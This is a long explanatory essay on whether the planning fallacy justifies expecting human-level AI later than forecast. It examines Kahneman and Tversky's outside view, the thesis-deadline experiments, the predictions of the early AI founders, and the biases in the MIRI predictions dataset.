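# The planning fallacy as an argument that AI will arrive later than forecast

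## What is the planning fallacy, and why would it apply to AI forecasts?

The planning fallacy is people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named it in the 1970s. Some sceptics about artificial intelligence (AI) now apply it to AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. The level people ask about most is human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means a machine that can do the intellectual work people do. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do (Mitchell, 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*). No such machine existed by 1980. Sceptics expect present forecasts, some of which put human-level AI only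 a few years away, to be too early as well.

### Inside and outside views

In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished singular information, which is about the case at hand, from distributional information, which is about how similar cases turned out. In a forecast of a new novel's sales, the author, style and plot are singular information, and the sales of other novels are distributional. They argued that people rely on singular information even when they have little of it, and that this is why scientists and writers keep underestimating how long their projects will take, even after years of missing their own schedules. Wishful thinking explains some of this error, but people also make it when they are penalized for underestimating.

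They traced it to forecasters building an estimate from the details of the case, which *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) later called the inside view. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one can be large. With ten independent risks of 10 percent each, everything goes right only about 35 percent of the time. People judge these combined odds poorly, and the slack they add is rarely enough because they stay too close to their first guess.

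A forecaster taking the outside view sets those details aside and looks at how long such projects usually take. This requires choosing a reference class, the set of past cases to compare with the present one, and the choice takes judgement. For a novel, the class could be the author's other books, books on the same topic, or hardback novels in general. A wider class provides more data, but its cases are less similar to the present one.

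Planners in ordinary industries can often find a decent reference class of similar past projects. In 2005 the American Planning Association encouraged planners to use reference class forecasting alongside traditional methods, according to *From Nobel Prize to project management*. But Kahneman and Tversky listed problems with almost no relevant reference class, such as predicting the date of an effective cure for leukaemia. Predicting when human-level AI will arrive seems much closer to that problem than to predicting when a building will be finished.

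### Students and the people watching them

Buehler, Griffin and Ross ran the best-known experiments, reported in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994). They telephoned 37 psychology students finishing honours theses and asked each for a best guess of the submission date. They also asked for one date if everything went as well as it possibly could and another if everything went as poorly as it could. The students who finished took 55.5 days on average.

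| Forecast | Average days predicted | Students who finished in time |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Everything goes poorly | 48.6 | 48.7% |

Four students still had not finished when the record-keeping stopped two semesters later. The averages leave them out, so the real delay was worse.

The forecasts were still informative, because students who predicted later dates tended to finish later. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77. The average worst-case prediction was closer to the average actual time than the average best guess was, but individual worst-case predictions typically missed by 23.2 days, compared with 22.6 days for best guesses.

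In a later study, Buehler and colleagues had students write down their thoughts while forecasting when they would finish a computer assignment. Plans were mentioned by 93.5 percent and past experience by 8.9 percent. Students who finished late attributed the delay to causes they rated as more temporary and more specific than the causes punctual students gave. Recalling their own record did not make students more realistic. The bias disappeared only when the researchers had them connect that record with the current assignment. Forecasts that were too long then balanced those that were too short, but the average size of the error did not shrink.

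The last study matters most for AI. In it, 123 other students each predicted when somebody else would finish the computer assignment. The people doing the work predicted 5.5 days on average and took 6.8. The observers predicted 8.5 days on average, which was too long and no more accurate. Nearly half of the observers mentioned the other person's past record, while almost none of the people doing the work mentioned their own. Even observers who saw only the person's plans predicted 8.0 days.

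Buehler and colleagues expected observers to guess too early whenever a task takes longer than the same person's earlier ones, so they did not conclude that observers always guess late. But the bias they demonstrated was in people forecasting their own work, on tasks with plenty of precedents.

### The argument about AI

Applied to AI, the reasoning goes as follows.

1. Past forecasts of human-level AI ran short. Their dates arrived and the machine did not.
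2. Today's forecasters work in the same way. They look at current systems, picture the steps that remain and estimate how long those steps will take.
3. So today's dates are probably too early as well, and anyone who relies on them should move them later.

Step 2 carries most of the weight, and it can fail in two places.

Early AI forecasts may be the wrong reference class for current ones. A forecaster in 1960 was guessing about a field a few years old. A forecaster in 2026 can examine decades of research and widely used systems, and may be extrapolating a measured trend instead of listing remaining steps, so the two forecasts may have little in common beyond their subject. Sceptics answer that every generation had some reason to think its own case was new. When a reader suggested that technology cycles are getting shorter, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied under his August 2026 essay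 *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that the reader was making the "this time is different" mistake. Brooks has partial support from Kahneman and Tversky, who held that detailed knowledge of a case makes it feel unique and so leads people to overlook the relevant statistics. This justifies distrusting a feeling that a case is new, but not dismissing evidence that it is. A sceptic could have given the same reply about any technology the year before it arrived.

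AI development also differs from a building project, which needs every step to go right. Human-level AI could come from any of several laboratories, or by more than one method, so a delay on one route need not delay the result. A forecaster who pictures only one route may therefore predict too late a date. Having several routes protects less against delay the more they depend on the same things, since laboratories that use similar methods and chips could all stall together.

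Another weakness in the argument is that many forecasters are not building AI. The founders of the field were predicting the outcome of their own work. So was Chris Urmson, a former leader of Google's self-driving car project, who, as Brooks recounts in an earlier essay, had hoped that driverless cars would be so plentiful by 2020 that his son would not need a driving licence. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, is a forecasting group. *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) reports its estimate that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design ever better AI systems, will start in 2027. The thesis study does not imply that such a group will guess too early, and the observer study, taken at face value, suggests that it would guess too late.

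But outsiders can also expect a technology too soon. In *Self driving car bets*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes doing so himself. In 2016 he thought self-driving technology could plausibly be ready in seven years and gave a 60 percent probability to its reaching ten cities, although people he talked to in the industry were very sceptical. By 2018 his probability had fallen below 50 percent. If the planning fallacy were the cause, we would expect the insiders to have been more optimistic than he was. A sceptic can cite the case as evidence that technology tends to take longer than forecast, but needs some other explanation of why.

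Builders may also have reasons to name early dates. Flyvbjerg (2003), responding to an article by Kahneman and his co-author Dan Lovallo, complained that they underrated the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts to get ventures started. A chief executive who announces an early date to attract investors, while privately expecting a later one, is not committing the planning fallacy. It is sensible to ask what he gains from the date, because statistics about honest mistakes won't show how much earlier it is than the one he expects.

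### Capability and deployment

"When will AI arrive?" can refer to capability, meaning what a system can do when tested, or to deployment, meaning its use at scale in the economy. Brooks thinks people make wild predictions because they switch between the two. He estimates that a research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then typically takes another twenty years or more to spread, and hardware takes longer. Technologies have reshaped the economy only after more than fifty years of continuous use at scale.

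His example is driverless cars. He saw a talk about a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich in 1987, and in 2012 he rode in a forerunner of the cars now run by Waymo, Google's former self-driving project. In August 2026 he took a Waymo in San Francisco, where the company has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles, and the car dropped him at the wrong place. The same prediction could be early, late or still open, depending on which of these events the forecaster had in mind.

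The distinction also lets a person doubt forecasts of AI's social effects while accepting forecasts of its capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, expect AI's effects to depend on deployment, however fast capabilities grow. They do not base this view on failed predictions of capability. They praise the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about the technology as "eerily accurate", but note that his predictions about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction.

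### The sceptics' case

Mitchell's claim is mainly about capability. She says AI moves in cycles in which a new method does something striking, researchers predict general intelligence, funding rises, progress stalls and funding falls. In 1984 the computer scientist Drew McDermott described a possible collapse in which autonomous vehicles failed to appear and funding disappeared within five years, and a slump came roughly on that schedule.

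Her paper lists missed dates and also explains why forecasters would keep making the same mistake, as step 2 requires. Forecasters treat success at a narrow task as progress towards general intelligence, which the engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. They judge difficulty by what people find hard, although engineers built machines that played expert chess long before they could build one that could navigate a crowded pavement. They name a test "reading comprehension" and then take a high score as proof of comprehension. They also assume that intelligence doesn't need a body.

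Any of these errors could make a forecast too short, but it is harder to say how much they did so. Mitchell opened by listing self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions as promises that had proved much harder to keep than many people expected. AI companions had become common by 2025, when Narayanan and Kapoor counted their prevalence among the effects that had surprised most observers, and driverless taxis now carry passengers. Both technologies arrived later than forecast, the cars by some years. Mitchell also treated two surveys, in which researchers gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040–2060, as part of the general optimism. It is too early to count those forecasts as failures.

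In *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2025) discusses deployment. In May 2018 Fiat Chrysler announced that Waymo would buy up to 62,000 minivans for its driverless fleet. Lee was an observer too, and he shared the optimism. He had started covering the industry closely a year earlier, believing that it was on the verge of large-scale commercial use. In January 2025 he wrote that the mood in AI felt a lot like the mood of 2018. Eight years after the announcement, Waymo had 4,000 licensed vehicles in San Francisco. The difference is a useful warning about purchase plans and fleet sizes, but it is much weaker evidence about when a system will be able to do a given intellectual task.

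Brooks made the broadest version of the case in November 2026, in *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does*, which begins with steam. Steam engines pumped water out of coal mines from 1712, but it took 57 years for a separate condenser to make them efficient enough for wider use. They then transformed factories, shipping and railways. Around 1900, steam stopped being the answer to new problems. Cars came to use other engines, and steam never suited aeroplanes. Brooks's claim about AI is mainly about capability. Brooks thinks the same could happen to neural networks and reinforcement learning, the methods behind current AI, and that their successors would need decades of sustained work, as all new technologies do.

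Suppose Brooks is right about steam and about technologies in general. A short timeline for AI can still stand if present methods are enough, but the date may move back by decades if they aren't. Brooks doesn't say which is more likely; he writes that nobody knows how far current methods can go. His rule about decades doesn't by itself favour a late date either, because the decades may already have passed. By his own count, learning methods have an eighty-year history. The disagreement is therefore about whether human-level AI needs a new idea or more work on the existing ones, and Simon's mistake in 1960 is little evidence either way.

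The economist John Quiggin (2026) puts the argument most briefly in *The Singularity has been postponed*, joking that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is twenty years away. The joke is about capability, though much of the 2005 book review he reprints under it is about how little computing had changed transport and the rest of the physical economy. If the forecast date always stayed twenty years away, that would be very good evidence for the sceptics, but recent forecasts have shifted in both directions. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how scepticism about short timelines grew during 2025, before many experts suddenly predicted an imminent intelligence explosion in early 2026.

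### Later, wider, or no forecast at all

People who accept some version of the argument conclude that the date should move later, that the forecaster should be less certain, or that people should ignore the forecast, and they often don't separate these three conclusions. Kahneman and Tversky recommended versions of the first two, with a formula for each, and rejected the third.

To move an estimate, they pull it towards the average of the reference class:

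corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (first guess − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes, from 0 (the predictions are uninformative) to 1 (they are perfect). If an editor expects a novel to sell 12,000 copies, similar books average 4,000, and ρ is about 0.6, the corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800. Nobody has built human-level AI, so neither the average completion time for past forecasts nor their correlation with outcomes can be calculated. Each forecast gives only a minimum delay. Simon predicted twenty years, for example, and the actual time will be at least sixty-six. A sceptic can therefore argue that a forecast should be later, but cannot calculate how much later.

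The second formula gives the width of a forecaster's range of plausible outcomes, which should be √(1 − ρ²) times the width of the range for the whole class. With ρ at 0.4 that comes to 92 percent, so moderately good information barely narrows the range. An overconfident forecaster should widen her range, but that alone does not mean she should expect AI later. Suppose her median forecast, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, is 2036, and she is 80 percent sure of a date between 2032 and 2042. If she keeps the median and widens the range, she must give more probability to the years before 2032 as well as to those after 2042, although there is more room on the late side because the event cannot happen in the past.

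Kahneman and Tversky thought that the intuitive predictions of knowledgeable people contain much useful information and should be corrected rather than ignored. For example, the thesis students' predicted dates were three weeks too early on average but still a good guide to who would finish first. Someone who discards every AI timeline still has to plan on some assumption about when the technology will come, and assuming that it won't come for a long time is also a forecast.

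## What did the early AI researchers predict, and how wrong were they?

Sceptics mostly cite a few statements that a small number of researchers made between 1955 and 1970. Some of these statements gave a date for human-level AI, and the date passed without it. Others promised much less than people now remember. The boldest is attributed to Marvin Minsky, who denied making it.

### One summer at Dartmouth

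The name "artificial intelligence" comes from a workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that ten men spend two months on the subject. They wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for people, and improve themselves. They thought that "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems" during the summer.

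The proposers forecast an advance on at least one of the four problems, not human-level AI, and they gave no date for solving any of them. They were bolder about hardware. They wrote that existing computers might be too slow and small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but that the major obstacle was that people could not yet write programs that made full use of them. The IBM 701, a large computer in wide use at the time, had about nine kilobytes of memory.

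The Dartmouth proposers did not promise to finish their tasks in a summer. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) nevertheless judges the proposal by whether the tasks were finished. It calls the proposal plausible for its time but very wrong, because every task proved much harder than the proposers thought. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed early AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives better evidence of over-optimism. He cites a report that McCarthy, one of the proposers, said in 2006 that the workshop had not lived up to his expectations because AI was harder than they had thought.

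The proposal was also a grant application. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls the name "artificial intelligence" a marketing term that tied together diverse projects and appealed to the funder. If she is right, the proposal is poor evidence of what its authors believed, and so of any bias in their beliefs.

### Ten years for chess, twenty for everything else

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon gave a banquet speech in Pittsburgh that he had written with his colleague Allen Newell. They published it the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), and Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, that one would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and that one would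 write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. They also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements.

Simon warned his audience that successful examples were "still very few". One program had learned to tell two printed characters apart, another found proofs in logic, and a third played a fair game of checkers. Simon's own chess program was poor, and he conceded to Stewart (1994), in *Herbert A. Simon*, that a ten-year-old had beaten it.

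IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty years after the speech instead of the predicted ten. In 1994 Simon held that the other three predictions had come true and that the chess date was off by only a factor of four. In an email exchange in *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called the forecasts "a highly successful exercise in futurology" that he would repeat for the same reasons. He could grade himself so generously because the words "important" and "considerable" in the predictions set no clear test.

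People who knew more about chess did not reliably make better forecasts. Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes someone who laughed at the ten-year forecast because he "knew too much about chess", and he was right. But around 1973 the chess player David Levy speculated that no program would become an International Master before 2000, and said that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. According to Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*, he had changed his mind by 1979.

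Simon's broader forecast, that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, comes from his 1960 essay *The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?* Some writers date it to 1965, which moves the deadline from 1980 to 1985, because the essay is also part of his book *The Shape of Automation*, as the list of the book's contents in *expert systems and artificial intelligence in decision support systems* shows. *The Logic Theorist and its children* dates a Simon forecast for 1985 to the late 1960s. Anyone who tallies failed predictions from such retellings can easily count this one twice.

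Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon says in the same passage that people would keep a comparative advantage in many jobs. Under comparative advantage, work goes to whoever is relatively better at it, even if someone else is better in absolute terms. Simon imagined computers a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. Employers would then want fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers, even though the computers were better at both jobs.

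The example shows why the passage does little to soften the forecast. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, points out that comparative advantage governs how people use machines, not what the machines can do. He also quotes stronger claims from the same essay, in which Simon expected the technical means to exist in much less than twenty-five years to replace "any and all human functions in organizations", and said it would be surprising if machines had not duplicated the brain's problem-solving within ten years. The usual reading is therefore right that Simon made a forecast about what machines would be able to do and that it failed, but he did not forecast that everyone would be out of work.

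Langlois thinks the essay predicted future jobs remarkably well. That doesn't show that its forecast of machine capability was right, since people would have kept those jobs whether machines were relatively worse at them or could not do them at all.

### Good and Minsky

I. J. Good, a mathematician and cryptologist, expected AI to surpass human level and design better machines, setting off an explosion of scientific progress. Muehlhauser traced four of his guesses.

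| Year | Forecast | Date given |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | About 1979, within a range of roughly 1972 to 1989 |
| 1962 | A machine that designs a better one, leading to an explosion in science | 1978 |
| 1965 | An "ultraintelligent" machine, far better than any person at all intellectual work | More likely than not before the century ended |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years |

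Good's 1959 guess assumed that somebody would build the machine within a hundred years, which he considered more likely than not but not certain. Since he left some probability for later or never, his overall median must have been later than 1979. Between 1962 and 1970 he pushed his date back by sixteen years, so he expected a longer wait in 1970 than he had in 1962. His last range ended in 2004.

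Minsky said in 1961 that machines may surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was 33 then, and he died in 2016. Because he said "may", it is hard to call this a failed prediction. He was firmer in 1967, when he wrote that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". If a generation is twenty-five or thirty years, that deadline passed in the 1990s. Programs could do many more intellectual tasks by then, but researchers had not solved the problem.

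A much shorter timeline appeared in *Life* magazine in 1970, when the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, wrote a long rebuttal and later called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, another researcher who had spent time with Darrach, said many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also misspelt the name of Shakey, the robot he was writing about, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He claimed Shakey could explore the moon for months without direction, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

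Minsky's denial also has a weakness. He later recalled sharing McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might be four to four hundred years away, but Muehlhauser found no record of him endorsing that estimate before 1981. The *Life* quotation is too doubtful to count as a failed forecast.

### What other researchers thought

Darrach wrote that fifteen years was a common answer among Minsky's colleagues. Estimates were longer in a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field, reported by the AI researcher Donald Michie. Asked when computers would show adult human-level intelligence, 27 percent said within 20 years, 32 percent said in 20 to 50 years and 42 percent said in more than 50. The median answer was therefore between 1992 and 2022. The largest group was right to expect it to take more than 50 years, while the 27 percent who expected it within 20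 were wrong.

The survey was taken near the end of the optimistic years, so it can't show what the same people would have said in 1960. But there were doubters then too. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had signed the Dartmouth proposal, but in 1961 he said that computers and brains worked in very different ways. He said that recognizing patterns or translating languages might need a new type of machine, in which groups of components performed a function together. Two years later he wrote that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. When McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, to be more optimistic at the 1961 discussion, he asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

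Most early papers on AI gave no timeline. Muehlhauser suggests that optimists may have had more reason to write down their expectations, in which case the surviving quotations make the field look more confident than it was. He places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973, and thinks people commonly exaggerate that hype when they quote the best-known predictions. After 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect.

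The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that reproduce a specialist's decisions in a narrow job. One of them configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Muehlhauser admits that the evidence about what people expected is mixed. Still, the collection of predictions he examined contains only three forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, and all three were based on extrapolating computing power. The collapse of the boom is good evidence that investors expected too much from expert systems, but it is little evidence about AI timelines, because hardly anybody was publishing them.

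### Why the forecasts failed

The planning fallacy could plausibly explain why the early forecasts were too optimistic, since Simon, Minsky and McCarthy were forecasting their own field's work. The roboticist Hans Moravec later wrote that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. But the students in the planning experiments had years of finished assignments to learn from, while AI researchers in 1957 had no comparable experience because nobody had built a thinking machine.

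Armstrong and his co-authors suggest that the Dartmouth group was implicitly taking an outside view. Its members had a record of reducing complicated problems to simple models and then building something useful, and AI looked like another problem of that kind. If so, their mistake was choosing the wrong reference class, and being told to consult their past projects would have made them more confident.

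The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gave another diagnosis in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. He wrote that researchers repeatedly succeeded on a simple problem, made lofty claims, ran into unexpected difficulties and ended up disappointed. In his view, they had mistaken the first success for a first step towards general intelligence. A 1982 *Fortune* article, which Muehlhauser quotes, called this the "first-step fallacy" and attributed the missing second step to combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in possibilities as a problem gets larger.

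Chess shows how fast the number of possibilities grows. In Simon's example, a player has about 20 possible moves and the opponent about 20 replies, giving 400 combinations. The player's next move brings the total to 8,000, and three more moves bring it to 64 million. A program that works well on a small version of a problem may therefore be useless on the full one. Dreyfus thought language had difficulties of its own, because people use context to resolve ambiguities and he did not believe computers could.

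If the founders had only underestimated the work, each milestone should have come late but still led towards the next, whereas if Dreyfus was right, a milestone could arrive without bringing general intelligence any closer. Many early researchers believed that a few principles underlay all intelligent behaviour and that a machine which mastered chess would reveal them, but Deep Blue's victory did not lead to general intelligence. Chess computers had also improved by a different method from Simon's. His program tried to pick out a few promising moves, as a person does, while by 1994 the best machines examined 50 million positions before each move. Planning bias may explain some of the thirty-year delay in chess, but Dreyfus's diagnosis better explains why the larger forecasts failed.

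Dreyfus also went too far. He wrote that nothing could then be done directly towards building intelligent machines, and that in the long run people should think about non-digital ones. But the programs that now handle ambiguous language run on digital computers. Muehlhauser, who finds the critique impressive and largely correct, partly excuses him on the grounds that when Dreyfus wrote that a "digital computer" could not do something, he often meant one programmed with 1960s methods. That reading doesn't fit well with Dreyfus's recommendation of non-digital machines.

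Armstrong and colleagues also distinguish goals that need only hard work from goals that need new ideas. Planners can often use past projects to estimate how long the first kind will take, but not the second. Their example of the second kind is the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859, and they ask how anyone would predict when it will be solved. The founders' dates make most sense if AI needed mainly hard work. If it needed new ideas, multiplying their estimates by a standard allowance for delay would not have produced a reliable date either.

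### How many independent failures?

Muehlhauser counted only five forecasts by the earliest AI scientists, all from before 1971, in the collection he examined. Even that count overstates the evidence about how often forecasters go wrong, because the forecasts were not independent. Simon and Newell wrote their predictions together, and when Minsky gave his optimistic view in 1961, he added that he believed Simon and his colleagues shared it.

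Five people who read the time from the same stopped clock will all be wrong, but they have made one error between them. The same applies to forecasters who all assume that success at chess or logic will carry over to everything else. For *n* forecasts with errors of similar size, the average is about as informative as this many independent forecasts:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here *r* is the correlation between any two forecasters' errors. Five forecasts count as five independent ones if *r* is 0, but as only about 1.2 if *r* is 0.8. The 0.8 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the correlation among the founders' errors, but their shared assumption suggests that the correlation was high.

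A sceptic can fairly reply that a whole field may share a mistake today as well. That is a reason to examine what current forecasters are assuming, since their agreement doesn't show that their assumptions are true. In 1961 a listener would have learned more from Shannon's account of how brains differ from computers than from another optimistic date from one of Simon's colleagues.

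## Do collected AI predictions show a consistent bias?

A few forecasts by colleagues who shared an assumption cannot show how AI forecasters behave in general, but a larger sample might. The best-known is the MIRI dataset, a collection of public AI predictions since 1950. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter compiled it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then called the Singularity Institute. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed it and found that forecasters tended to predict dates about twenty years ahead. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, include this "moving horizon" among the biases of expert surveys, but note that the dataset is limited.

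### Ninety-five dates

The collection holds 257 predictions, broadly defined. Some are philosophical arguments, for example that computers can't think because they have no bodies. Armstrong and Sotala could extract a date for human-level AI from only 95, and very few of those included a probability.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, the stated year if it came with a 50 percent probability, and the median member's date for a group of experts. If someone had predicted only partial AI or superintelligence, he used that date unchanged. He also had to decide whether "within thirty years" meant a range or a deadline. Such decisions can matter a lot. Under the midpoint rule, AI "within about 100 years" can come out fifty years earlier than AI "in about 100 years", although the two speakers probably mean much the same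 thing. That example comes from *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, in which the research group AI Impacts describes its re-edited version of the collection.

Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of 62 predictions by people they classed as experts (34 percent) put AI's arrival 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, as did 13 of 33 predictions by non-experts (39 percent). Fifteen predictions had already failed, and their time horizons had a similar distribution to those of the other two groups. One popular explanation for the cluster is that forecasters who predict AI in twenty years get credit for working on something important and will have retired before they can be proved wrong.

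But about two thirds of the predictions fell outside that range, and gaps of fifty years between experts were common. Armstrong and Sotala treated this disagreement as strong evidence that experts forecast AI badly. Psychological research had led them to expect this, because it finds that people judge best on repetitive tasks with quick feedback, and someone who predicts the date of human-level AI gets no feedback for decades.

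They concluded that there were strong grounds for "dramatically increasing the uncertainty in any AI timeline prediction", but they did not propose moving the dates later. They thought that recent forecasters might well share the biases of those who had failed. This is close to the sceptics' argument, though a sceptic who cites the paper to support a later date is going beyond its conclusion.

### The column that did not record expertise

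In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column separating experts from non-experts. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) explains that the column used for the comparison recorded how each person had reached the prediction. One of its eight possible entries was "Expert authority", which seems to have covered experts who relied on intuition and non-experts who relied on experts. An expert who used a model or an argument went into the other group.

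62 predictions carried that entry, the same number as the supposed experts. Five people, including I. J. Good and Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups. The expert group included Brad Darrach, the journalist behind the disputed *Life* quotation, but not the AI researcher Marcus Hutter.

Both authors agreed that the finding rested on an error. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala attributed the error to a miscommunication about how he had coded the data. He also argued that expert forecasts still deserved little trust, since experts contradicted one another, many past predictions had failed, and the psychological research was unaffected. This is a fair criticism of individual forecasts. If one expert says 2030 and another says 2080, at least one is badly wrong. But the disagreement doesn't show whether experts as a group are too early or too late, and their median could still be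 informative, as AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) points out.

Armstrong supplied replacement figures, which Grace published with her correction. They sort the forecasters by field:

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

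The groups now look different. Armstrong still saw a preference for 10 to 25 years in every group except "others", but he called the data "incredibly sparse". AI Impacts counted only 13 AGI researchers, so 54 percent of them is about seven people. The range is also wider than the 2012 range, so the percentages can't be compared directly with the earlier ones.

In the AI Impacts version of the dataset, the median date in predictions made since 2000 was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. AGI researchers may give earlier dates because they know more about the problem, or because optimists are more likely to choose that field. The dataset doesn't show which group was more accurate.

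### Why failed predictions look short

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* uses an example to explain a separate fault in comparing failed predictions with all predictions. Three forecasters each make a prediction in 1980, 1990 and 2000. One always says AI is ten years away, another says twenty and the third says thirty. By the end of 2010, six of the nine predictions have failed: all three ten-year predictions, two of the twenty-year ones and one of the thirty-year ones. Ten-year predictions make up half the failures but only a third of all predictions, because short predictions come due sooner, even though the forecasters' habits never changed.

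The whole collection would resemble the failures only if the forecasters of 2010 were much more optimistic than their predecessors. Nine new predictions would produce this resemblance if six were for AI in ten years, three for twenty and none for thirty. So the resemblance that Armstrong and Sotala found is poor evidence that forecasters have kept the same habits, and taken at face value it suggests that the habits changed. The distortion would be negligible if predictions were typically made a century apart, but in the MIRI dataset the typical gap between predictions and the typical forecast are both around twenty years.

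The early part of the collection is missing pessimists as well. It has no prediction from before the 1990s that puts AI more than fifty years away. In his 2012 blog post *AI timeline predictions*, Armstrong explains that early pessimists tended to call AI impossible, so he had no date to plot. Later pessimists were more willing to say "in a century or two", and those predictions counted.

### What survives the corrections

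AI Impacts cut the 95 predictions to 65. It removed duplicates, survey results that the original dataset had entered as single predictions, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years. It also added some missing predictions. For each prediction, it then recorded the first year by which the forecaster's statement implied that AI was more likely than not to have arrived. The median time from the prediction to that year was thirty years.

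All six predictions from before 1980 gave a shorter wait than the median. If each had an even chance of falling below it, the probability of all six doing so would be 1 in 64, or 1.6 percent. The real evidence is weaker, because this calculation treats the six as independent and the founders' forecasts were not. The 1972 survey of computer scientists shows no such optimism, but the public forecasts of that period seem to have been unusually early.

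Predictions made before and after 2000 look alike. The share of forecasters expecting AI within any given number of years differs between the two groups by at most about 15 percentage points, which could easily be chance. This similarity is not very surprising, since most of the predictions were made only a decade or two apart. So although a lot had happened in the field, the similarity gives a sceptic only weak grounds for saying that forecasters ignore such developments.

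Public statements also tend to give earlier dates than surveys of similar people. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with matching statements in the dataset. Three surveys had clearly later medians than the matching statements, by 7, 11 and 23 years, one was two years earlier, and the others fell within the expected range. AI Impacts put the difference at around a decade in that comparison, but its *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* puts it at less than a decade.

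Optimists have more reason to publish, as Muehlhauser suspected of the early researchers. An author describing the year 2050 will mention human-level AI if she expects it by 2040, but may leave it out if she expects it in 2080. The people compiling the data can add to this bias. The original dataset included the futurist Ray Kurzweil's bet that a computer would pass for human in conversation by 2029, but left out his opponent's bet that it would not.

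This kind of bias can make the published sample skew early even if every forecaster reports an honest and careful estimate. It is a good reason to trust a survey over a collection of quotations, but someone who has worked out her own date doesn't need to change it because of this bias.

Surveys have selection problems too, because people who expect rapid progress are more likely to enter the field. AI Impacts guessed that surveying an optimistic group could shift the median by around two decades, more than publication does. Some of the surveys were also very small, and one of the seven had only 21 respondents, participants at a 2009 AGI conference who answered on paper and without anonymity (Müller and Bostrom, 2016, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*).

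### Do forecasters expect AI just in time to save them?

Personal wishful thinking could also bias predictions. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk about people who had publicly predicted that they would be able to copy their minds into computers. She plotted the dates they predicted against the years they would turn seventy, and according to Brooks the two matched for each person. She did not write up the talk or keep the data.

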